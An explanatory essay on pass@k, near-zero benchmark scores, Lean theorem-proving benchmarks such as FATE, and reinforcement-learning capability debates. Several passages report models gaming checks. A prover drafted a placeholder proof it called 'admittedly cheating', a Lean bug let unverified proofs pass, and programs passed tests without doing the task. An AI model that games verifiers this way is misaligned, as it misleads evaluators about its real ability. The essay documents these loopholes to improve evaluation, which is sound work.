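*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning. The study grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to get both an accepted and a rejected response, and experts then reread a sample of the accepted ones. They judged 28% of these wrong for problems that needed two attempts, and 49% for problems that needed five to eight. The better of two language models used as judges flagged only 12% and 24%, so a model is a poor substitute for an expert here.

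One way to measure f is to run the checker on outputs that must be wrong. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for image generators by pairing images with prompts written for other images. One checker passed 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs. Even at that rate, a prompt the model can never satisfy would have a pass@256 of 7.7%, or 32% at the rate's 95% upper bound.

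FATE's results allow a similar test. Four of the general models made 25,600 attempts on FATE-H, and the checker accepted none. At a false-acceptance rate f of 0.05%, it would have wrongly accepted about 13. The 95% upper bound on f is 0.012%, or less than one false acceptance in o3's 6,400 attempts. o3's seven accepted proofs are also too concentrated to be random errors, since they fall on only three of the 100 problems. If false acceptances were equally likely on every attempt, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 300,000. But a loophole in a particular problem could produce the same kind of cluster, and if only some models used it, the others would still score zero.

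On benchmarks with short answers, lucky guesses have the same effect as false acceptances. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, as in the American contest AIME, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time and 64 guesses give a pass@64 of 6.2%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 64 guesses almost always include the right one. Careless answer matching is even worse than guessing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested a deliberately faulty checker that accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere before the final answer. The checker passed 83% of wrong responses, while a strict version passed none.

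Running Lean's automatic proof commands on each problem is the nearest equivalent to a random-guessing baseline, since random guessing won't produce a Lean proof of a graduate-level theorem. If one of the commands finds a proof unaided, a model's success on that problem is weak evidence of its ability.

### Reading the accepted proofs

Three false acceptances could account for an entire score of 3%, so someone should read every accepted proof. This isn't much work when there are so few. o3 had seven accepted proofs on FATE-H, and the four successful models together had fewer than 100.

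FATE's automatic checks block the simplest tricks. The keyword search stops a model from declaring the theorem as an axiom, and the text comparison stops it from proving an easier theorem. The ban on the placeholder "sorry" would catch a proof that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 drafted for one FATE-H problem, because the draft contained little else. The model's reasoning about this draft includes the phrase "admittedly cheating".

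But Lean itself had a bug at the time that could make a file appear to compile even though Lean had never verified the theorem. The command `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that might finish a proof and leaves a placeholder in the meantime. Lean normally warns about the placeholder, but in versions before 4.20.0, a certain kind of type error could make it stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on other benchmarks.

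FATE tested the same family of provers on Lean versions 4.13.0 to 4.19.0, all of which had this bug, and `apply?` isn't among the forbidden keywords that Jiang and colleagues name. This doesn't show that any FATE success is false, but a quick search of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 23 accepted FATE-H proofs would show whether any of them use the command. The checking process in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* rejects files that contain `apply?` or added axioms. A second language model then looks for subtler tricks and checks that the theorem is unchanged.

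A valid proof can also be worthless because the problem is misstated. An early version of one combinatorics problem concerned a repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean file encoded this as the assumption that no number below N is a period. That includes 0, and every word repeats after 0 steps, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them. A two-line proof would pass all of FATE's checks. A reader should therefore look for proofs that derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone.

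An unusually short solution is another warning sign. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a fluid-simulation task in which a 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything, by evaluating formulas printed in the task description. Longer solutions need reading too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes incorrect programs that pass weak tests and look like honest attempts.

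If nobody can read the proofs, evaluators can count a problem as solved only when at least two attempts succeed, as Wang, Wu and colleagues did for images. On FATE-H, this rule lowers o3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 3% to 2%, level with Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. The rule guards against isolated errors, but not against a loophole that a model finds repeatedly. It also discards most real successes on very hard problems. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 6.2% chance of at least one correct proof in 64 attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of two or more.

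## Results when the proving method or the model changed

By the end of 2025, one system had proved 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, although the original scores of 3% and 0% had suggested that these problems were too hard for language models. The new results don't contradict the upper bounds on the original success rates, because those bounds hold only for a fixed model and protocol, and both had changed. To judge what the near-zero scores meant, we need to separate the effect of better models from that of better methods.

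### Correct proofs in words, no proofs in Lean

FATE itself contained evidence that the problems weren't out of reach. Besides DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs, the ones in words, Jiang and colleagues had algebraists grade those of the three specialized provers, again one per problem:

| Model | FATE-H, informal | FATE-H, Lean in 64 attempts | FATE-X, informal | FATE-X, Lean in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
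| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was by far the best of the four at the mathematics, but it was the only one that proved nothing in Lean on FATE-H. Its informal scores were close to those of the PhD students and postdocs on FATE-H (73%) and above theirs on FATE-X (21%), although the humans had only half an hour per problem.

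If 71% of all DeepSeek-R1's FATE-H attempts contained a correct argument, the model produced about 4,500 correct arguments and turned none of them into a valid Lean proof. The 95% upper bound on its chance of turning a correct argument into valid Lean is then about one in 1,500. So its score of zero mostly measured how well it writes Lean.

The 71% may understate the model's mathematical ability. When Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 only for an informal proof, it did better than when it also had to write Lean. Telling it to finish the mathematics before starting on the Lean made almost no difference, because it already did so without being told.

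In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could prove more problems in Lean when given the argument. They used Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems stated in Lean. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half within 128 attempts. Adding a correct informal proof to the prompt did not change either score.

Jiang and colleagues suggested that models should be able to look up library theorems instead of recalling them from memory, and that developers should separate the informal proving from the translation into Lean. Later systems did both.

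### New scores on FATE-H and FATE-X

The 80% and 33% are results for *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a ByteDance system that Chen, Chen and colleagues described in December 2025. It divides the work among three models. The first writes an informal proof. The second turns that into a Lean outline, which derives the theorem from several lemmas (smaller theorems) whose proofs are still missing. The third, the prover, works on the lemmas in parallel, using Lean's error messages, a search engine for Mathlib, and Python. If the prover can't prove a lemma, the system breaks that lemma down in the same way. If the prover finds that a lemma is false, the second model revises the outline.

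The budget for each problem was ten days of computing on an H20, an Nvidia AI chip. Without the other two models, the prover scored 57% on FATE-H and 10% on FATE-X in eight runs of up to eight linked attempts each, where each new attempt starts from a summary of the previous one. Breaking problems into lemmas, together with the larger budget, therefore tripled the FATE-X score with the same prover.

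*Seed-Prover 1.5* also gives scores for the previous version, 35% on FATE-H and 9% on FATE-X. ByteDance had described that version in July 2025, months before Jiang and colleagues published their paper. So when they reported zeros on FATE-X for eight models writing whole proofs without feedback, the earlier Seed-Prover could already prove some of the problems.

AxProverBase, the agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, is much simpler and has no special training for Lean. An ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes a proof and Lean compiles it. If that fails, the model gets the error messages, updates a short set of notes on what it has learned, and tries again, up to 50 times. It can also search Mathlib and the web. In a single run, the agent proved 66% of FATE-H and 24% of FATE-X. Across these and three other benchmarks, it cost an average of $12.60 per problem,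 including failures.

Two papers published in October 2026 report further FATE-H results. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a search method that starts from theorems resembling the query and then follows their dependencies through Mathlib. With this search, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 81 of the 100 problems. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, with several search engines and a budget of $1 per problem. The best result was 39.3%.

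| System | Model | Budget per problem | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of FATE's eight models | o3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 64 attempts, no feedback | 3% | 0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | ByteDance's own | 18 H20-days | 35% | 9% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | ByteDance's own | 10 H20-days | 80% | 33% |
| AxProverBase | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 rounds of feedback | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Code with Lean Finder V2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1 | 39% | not tested |
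| Feedback loop with Lean Graph Search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 rounds of feedback | 81% | not tested |

Xu and colleagues call their 81% a "pass@32", but the 32 refers to rounds of feedback within one run. Each run is a single attempt, so the score is a pass@1 in the usual sense and isn't directly comparable with FATE's pass@64.

The later systems didn't simply write more. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1.1 million tokens for its 64 attempts at a FATE-H problem. AxProverBase used about 1.0 million per problem, and less than a third of those were output. Most were error messages, notes and earlier code that the model read. DeepSeek-R1's informal scores of 71% and 33% were much closer than its Lean scores to what the later systems achieved in Lean.

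### The same model with and without feedback

Every row of the table changes both the model and the method, so we can't separate their effects from it. Separating them requires experiments that keep the model fixed.

The clearest result comes from the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the median human score was 2 points out of 120. Kung and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write complete Lean proofs, with 128 independent attempts per problem, and it solved none of them. Their agent LEAP, which uses the same model, solved all 12 within two runs. The sign test used earlier for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a p-value of 0.0005 for a result of 12 to 0.

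LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, it writes an outline that derives the theorem from lemmas, checks the outline with Lean, and then treats each lemma as a new theorem. It stores the lemmas in a shared graph so that one proof can be reused in several branches of the search. When Kung and colleagues removed the sharing, LEAP's score on the harder half of Lean-IMO-Bench fell from 56.7% to 40.0%. Hilbert, an older agent that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2, solved four of the Putnam problems.

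A run of LEAP involves far more work than a single attempt. It used about 10 million tokens on A5, the hardest Putnam problem. A smaller experiment by Kung and colleagues doesn't have this problem. On the 30 easier problems of Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six with 128 independent attempts, and 11 with one attempt and at most 20 revisions guided by Lean's error messages. The revision method solved nearly twice as many problems with about a sixth as many proofs, though with so few problems the sign test can't give a p-value below 0.06.

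*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* adds the parts of its agent one at a time and tests each version on 100 random problems from past Putnam contests. Claude Opus 4.5 on its own had a pass@20 of about 5%. Feedback from Lean helped most, even though the model saw only its latest attempt. Memory of earlier attempts helped second most, and search helped least. With notes it wrote for itself, the model proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than with a record of its last five attempts. With a larger thinking budget, the complete agent proved 54.7% of the full Putnam collection in one run.

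The gap is similar on LeanCat, a set of category theory problems closer in subject to FATE's. Its creators measured a pass@4 of 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 without an agent. The same model solved 59% in one run inside AxProverBase.

Search matters much more on FATE than on contest problems. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 47 FATE-H problems with feedback alone and 75 with the best search method. Adding a record of failed approaches raised the total to 81. On the 60 olympiad problems, the best search method raised the total only from 24 to 31. Seed-Prover 1.5 used its search engine about ten times per attempt on FATE-H but only once or twice on Putnam problems. Graduate algebra depends on a large body of existing theorems, while a contest problem usually needs only a few.

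But a search engine has to be good enough to justify its cost. With Lu and colleagues' $1 budget, Claude Code proved 34% of FATE-H without a special search engine, using ordinary text search and its recall of Mathlib. Two of the four search engines they tested lowered the score, to 27.3% and 30.7%, because reading unhelpful results used up the budget.

A better model can also improve results, but writing whole proofs without feedback can hide the difference between models. On the 100 Putnam problems, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all had a pass@20 of around 5%. In AxProverBase, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Much of that difference came from bad imports, which are lines at the start of the file that try to load a part of the library that doesn't exist. A bad import was the first error in 56% of Gemini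 3 Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models.

These results don't include a test of a newer model on FATE under the original protocol. The Putnam results suggest that such a model might still score low. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 35 FATE-H problems with up to eight rounds of feedback and no search engine, but it scored zero on the 2025 Putnam without feedback.

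### Why feedback beats more attempts

Suppose a proof has ten parts, and the model gets each part right half the time. It gets all ten right in one of every 1,024 attempts, on average. If Lean reports which parts are wrong, and the model keeps the correct parts and rewrites only the others, about five parts are still wrong after the first round and two or three after the second. After eight rounds, there is a 96% chance that the whole proof is finished.

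In general, if each part is right with probability q and there are m parts, an independent attempt succeeds with probability q^m. With feedback, the chance that a given part is still wrong after t rounds is (1 − q)^t, so the chance that the proof is complete is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^m.

For q = 50%, the two methods compare as follows:

| Parts in the proof | Success rate of one attempt | 64 independent attempts | 8 rounds of feedback |
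|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 87% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 92% |

The method hardly matters for the short proof. For the long one, independent attempts almost never succeed, but with feedback, one more round is enough to bring the success rate back to 96%. Feedback helps most when p is tiny because a tiny p often means that many things have to go right in the same attempt, and feedback lets the model get them right one at a time.

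Real proofs don't divide so neatly, since one error can hide others and fixing one can break something elsewhere. But Seed-Prover 1.5 and LEAP get fairly close to the ideal, because they save each lemma once Lean accepts it and never have to prove it again.

Feedback also helps with mistakes that a model makes every time. If a model always misremembers the name of a theorem that the proof needs, its independent attempts will all fail, however many it makes. After one error message, it can look up the correct name. Mistakes of this kind were very common on FATE-H. In AxProverBase, adding memory and search to the feedback cut errors from unknown names by 53% and syntax errors by 26%, which left more rounds for the proof itself.

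But a model has to be able to use the feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialized prover, solved three of the 30 easier problems on Lean-IMO-Bench with 128 independent attempts, but only two with one attempt and 20 revisions. Xu and colleagues added their record of failed approaches because their model kept submitting nearly the same failed proof even after feedback.

Breaking a theorem into lemmas can also lead to circular reasoning. LEAP has a second language model review each outline and reject lemmas that don't make the problem easier. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed to prove Putnam problem A5 in eight runs. In one case, it replaced a theorem with a lemma identical to it, word for word, and Lean accepted the outline because a theorem follows from itself.

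### Other reasons the scores rose

Some of the improvement on FATE may have come from training Seed-Prover 1.5 on FATE problems, or very similar ones, rather than from better proving. Jiang and colleagues took the problems from textbooks, exams and research papers, including Serge Lang's *Algebra* and David Eisenbud's *Commutative Algebra*. Both books are in the series *Graduate Texts in Mathematics*, and ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 partly on formalized versions of books from that series.

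AxProverBase could search the web during the test, where proofs of standard exercises are easy to find. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* defends this by arguing that the hard part is writing Lean that compiles. That was true for DeepSeek-R1 on FATE-H, but two-thirds of its informal proofs on FATE-X were wrong, so a proof found online could make a real difference there.

The library also changed. Seed-Prover 1.5 ran on Lean 4.22 and AxProverBase on Lean 4.24, both newer than the versions in the original tests, so they may have been able to cite some theorems that the earlier models had to prove from scratch.

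These concerns apply less to the experiments that keep the model fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same training whether it wrote whole proofs or worked inside LEAP, and LEAP received only the Lean statements of the Putnam problems.

### Scores that stayed near zero

As on FATE, scores rose quickly on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* FrontierMath checks final answers, so this increase can't come from models writing better Lean.

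These two cases don't show that a score near zero usually rises within a year, because people write about benchmarks where scores jumped and rarely about those where nothing happened. Finding out how often low scores rise would require listing every benchmark with a score near zero on a certain date and then following all of them. FATE was also a favorable case because its problems come from books, exams and papers, and mathematicians had already solved them.

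Formal Conjectures is a collection of mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, including many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. LEAP proved nine out of nine Erdős problems from it, without web search or an existing proof to follow. But Kung and colleagues chose those nine because another system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved them, so we can't use the 100% score to estimate what share of the whole collection LEAP could prove.

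*Seed-Prover 1.5* lists 15 Erdős problems that its system solved and describes them as relatively simple mathematically. The list leaves out problems whose Lean statements were faulty, where the system had proved only a trivial or simplified version.

Some low scores rose only slightly when the proving method improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench with 128 attempts at each. LEAP solved two of them, although it solved every algebra and number theory problem. On the eight harder combinatorics problems, LEAP solved two and the model on its own solved one.

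Even these scores depend on the protocol. Kung and colleagues attribute the geometry results to the difficulty of expressing olympiad geometry in Lean without special tools. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry is such a tool. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved the geometry problem in about 36 seconds, while Seed-Prover 1.5 took between 1 and 16.5 hours for each of the four problems it solved in Lean.

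## Whether pass@k marks the limit of what a model can do

Researchers often treat pass@k at a large k as the limit of a model's ability. If a model fails a problem in hundreds of attempts, they count the problem as one the model can't solve. Much of the evidence for and against this view comes from a debate about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

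### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The debate concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides which attempts earn a reward and training makes that kind of output more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. They tested several Qwen models and a Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and also ran tests on programming and visual problems. They drew 128 attempts per problem for most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 for the contest sets AIME24 and AMC23.

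With one attempt, the trained models did better. As k grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. The gap also widened as training went on. These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

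| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME24, the base model of this size solved 23 of 30 problems, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more often find solutions the base model could already produce, but adds no new ones and loses some. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the scores at every k.

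Losing four problems and gaining none on AIME24 could be luck (the sign test gives a p-value of 0.125), but the same pattern appeared on many benchmarks. The pattern also has a simple explanation. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 80% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the other 40. Pass@1 then rises from 2% to 48%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%. The trained model would fail all 256 attempts at nearly all of those 40 problems, though it could still solve each about once in 10,000 attempts.

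### "Can solve" needs a threshold

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability too. With unlimited attempts, a model would eventually write a correct proof of any theorem that has one within the length limit. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens at random would work with an "astronomically large k". If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a particular 1,000-token proof would turn up on average once in 10^5000 random attempts.

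A success rate can be exactly zero, however, when the evaluator uses top-p, a setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step. Many evaluators use it, including both of these groups. If they turned top-p off, the same model would have a positive success rate.

Saying that a model "can solve" a question is only informative with a threshold for its success rate. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible to a model if the model's success rate on it is above a chosen value. One way to choose that value is by cost. At a success rate of p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so someone who pays 10 cents per attempt and would spend $100 on a proof needs a rate of at least 0.1%. A run of 64 failures puts an upper bound of 4.6% on the success rate, which is good evidence that the model falls short of a 5% threshold but not of a 0.1% one. No number of failures could show that the rate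 is zero.

The threshold also matters for the claim that training only sharpens what the base model could already do. If any positive probability of success counts as an existing ability, no training method could add a new one, so the claim is true of every method. Yue and colleagues avoid this by considering only realistic numbers of attempts, between 128 and 1,024, which makes their claim a testable one about success rates above roughly one in a thousand.

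### Lucky answers at large k

Some of the base models' lead at large k might come from lucky guesses. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Random guessing would therefore solve about 19 of 30 problems, the same number the trained model solved in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

Models don't guess uniformly, though, and Yue and colleagues checked whether luck explained the base model's lead at large k. They removed 12 AIME24 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and it still scored higher than the trained model at large k. For the remaining problems with success rates below 5%, they read every attempt that reached the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The base model also overtook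 the trained model as k grew on programming problems, where a model would hardly ever pass all the tests by luck.

Guessing is a bigger problem when there are few possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender use a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts, the base model scored 100%. Random guessing among those 30 answers would already give a pass@64 of 89%.

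Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems on which the model's success rate is at least τ. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

To see why, take one problem with success rate p. It counts toward Cover@τ for every τ up to p. Integrating the weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the problem's pass@k. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 64, thresholds below 4.6% have 95% of the weight, so pass@64 is nearly the same for a problem the model solves a tenth of the time as for one it always solves.

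The trained models look much better at higher thresholds. On five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the base model's Cover@80% was 1.1%, and training with a common algorithm raised it to 12.0%. On the probability problems in this group, the base model was ahead only at very low thresholds, and its coverage had already dropped sharply at a threshold of 2.5%.

Requiring a minimum success rate also changes the ranking on FATE-H. If we treat the observed frequencies as success rates, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover each solve one problem at least 25% of the time, while o3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which lead at k = 64, solve none that often. But a threshold this high is hard to justify for Lean proofs, because the checker can identify one correct proof among a hundred attempts.

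Testing a low threshold takes many attempts per problem. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) notes that if the threshold is at most 1/k, one correct response out of k is enough to meet it. With FATE's 64 attempts, Cover@1% and Cover@0.1% would therefore both equal pass@64.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced *CoT-Pass@K* to exclude such cases. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The metric uses the standard pass@k estimator, except that c counts only the attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

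One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data cutoff. On two easier sets the difference was small, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

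These results depend on the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters that read each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found the same pattern whether they required one favorable verdict, a majority or all of them. But solutions had to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge could have rejected a base model's terse but sound argument. A few such mistakes could matter at K = 1,024, where one valid solution is enough to count a problem as solved. Yue and colleagues read base-model solutions to only a handful of hard problems, but they found valid solutions to most of them.

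This objection barely applies to FATE, because Lean checks the reasoning itself. Pass@k and CoT-Pass@K would therefore be the same, apart from loopholes and misstated theorems.

### Problems that models solved only after training

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues would be a trained model that solves problems its base model can't. Several groups report this, but their evidence of the base model's inability varies a great deal. The last column of this table gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate for one problem, chosen in advance, on which every attempt failed:

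| Study | Attempts per problem | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 16 | 17% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 64 | 4.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 128 | 2.3% |
| Yue and colleagues | 128 to 1,024 | 2.3% to 0.29% |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 to 16,384 | 1.2% to 0.018% |

ProRL is a method for unusually long reinforcement learning. Its developers had argued that long training expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the method on 3,404 questions. They gave the models 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. One ProRL model solved 36 questions that its base model never solved, but failed 163 that the base model had solved.

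Luck accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a question once in 2,048 attempts on average, there is nearly a 50% chance that only one of two 2,048-attempt runs will solve it. But luck produces losses and gains equally often, so while it could explain some of the 36 gains, it can't explain why there were 163 losses against them.

The gains were clearer on a few kinds of puzzle, where the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues had first corrected for a difference in formatting. The base model often wrote its answers in a format the checker rejected, such as a row of digits without the required spaces, while ProRL had learned the format by training on the same collection of puzzles. After Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, some of the trained model's advantage remained.

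For AI agents that use tools, success can depend on how many rounds of interaction each attempt allows, as well as on the number of attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define *PASS@(k,T)* as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may have to look up the director first and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do the second search, however many attempts it gets. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for agents that call tools or run code.

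Zhai and colleagues define an agent's limit as the set of problems it would solve with unlimited attempts, but they measured it with 64. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. They call this a substantial expansion, but a sign test gives a p-value of 0.22. On a control set of 100 mathematics problems without tools, three were gained and three lost. A second set of search questions again showed five gained and one lost. Together, the two search sets give a p-value of 0.04, which is modest evidence that training helped. It isn't evidence that the base agent couldn't have solved the ten new problems with more attempts, since its success rate on some of them could easily have been 1%.

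Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for a puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by their colored tapes, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence of colors. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of 0% on 100 test puzzles. After training, it solved nearly all of them.

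The base model had failed at least 12,800 attempts, so the upper bound on its average success rate is 0.023%, or about one success in 4,300 attempts. A rise from below that to nearly 100% is a new ability under any practical threshold. Training can therefore do more than raise the success rate on problems a model already solves in a realistic number of attempts, and a pass@128 of 0% doesn't show that a model can never learn to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues' findings may still describe ordinary training well, because Sun and colleagues had to change the rewards to get this result.

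### Training when every attempt fails

With the usual rewards, the same model learned nothing from the puzzles. Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which draws a group of attempts at one problem, gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each failure 0, and then computes for each attempt

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. The chance that a group contains at least one success is pass@k with k equal to the group size. With a success rate of 0.1% and groups of 16, that chance is 1.6%, so more than 98% of groups contain no success for the model to learn from.

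Sun and colleagues got around this by first giving the model partial credit for the share of test cases its program passed, which can differ between two failed programs. With this reward alone, progress stalled at fewer than one fully correct program in 10,000. But that was far enough from zero for them to switch back to rewarding only complete success. The success rate then stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps before rising sharply.

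Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but the kind of puzzle mattered. Training on puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the target family, while training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colors as binary digits did not. On a harder family, even with partial credit, the share of test cases passed rose a little and leveled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

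Training a model to improve its pass@k instead of its pass@1 helps with problems it rarely solves. Walder and Karkhanis derive rewards for this objective. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). With k = 8, a problem with a success rate near zero therefore counts about eight times as much as in ordinary training, while one with a success rate of 50% counts a sixteenth as much. The model gains little from improving on problems it already solves half the time.

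In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments on the MATH benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a pass@1 of 22.2% and a pass@16 of 42.6% when trained for pass@1, and 20.7% and 48.4% when trained for pass@8. They also report that training for pass@k restarted learning on hard problems where ordinary training had stalled.

However, the method can't learn from a group in which every attempt fails. It gives failed attempts some reward to encourage exploration, but only if another attempt in the group succeeded, so every reward is again zero. The version for graded scores avoids this when the failures earn different amounts of partial credit.

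A model trained with REIN, the method that rewards "I don't know" after 16 failures, does learn from such groups, but it learns to give up. Huang and colleagues subtract a point for "I don't know" if at least one answer in the group is correct, but at a success rate of 0.1% that rarely happens. As the model learns to abstain, it makes fewer real attempts, so a success in the next group becomes even less likely.

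This hardly matters for a user who wants one dependable answer. A Qwen model trained with REIN got 50.9% of all MATH questions right while declining to answer about a sixth of them. The standard instruction-tuned version got 49.8% right. But a question that a model solves once in a thousand attempts adds almost nothing to such a score, so losing the ability to solve it would show up only in a test with many attempts.

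## Measuring progress when complete success is too rare to count

With 64 attempts, evaluators can hardly distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts from one that solves it once in a million. To tell the two apart, they can keep sampling until a success appears, test the steps of the task separately, or help the model and measure how much help it needs.

### Sampling until the first success

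An evaluator can draw attempts until r of them are correct, rather than fixing the number of attempts in advance. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They set r to 1 or 2 and drew at most about 100,000 attempts per question.

Getting r successes takes r/p attempts on average, where p is the true success rate per attempt. The standard error of the estimated rate is roughly p/√r, so relative precision hardly depends on p. To get the standard error down to 30% of p, an evaluator needs about 11 successes, which takes about 11,000 attempts on average when p is 0.1%.

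With r = 1, the estimate is very imprecise. If the first correct attempt is the 1,000th, the exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%. The estimate is also biased upward, because a lucky early success makes it very large. When p is 0.1%, 1/K averages 0.69%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias if r is at least 2. The bias can't be usefully corrected for r = 1, since the only unbiased estimate is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise.

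Hu and colleagues wanted to predict what a larger model could do before anyone trained it. Small models scored zero on many tasks, and scores seemed to jump once models passed a certain size. The researchers suspected that the zeros came from coarse measurement, and found that small models had success rates around one in 100,000 that rose steadily with size.

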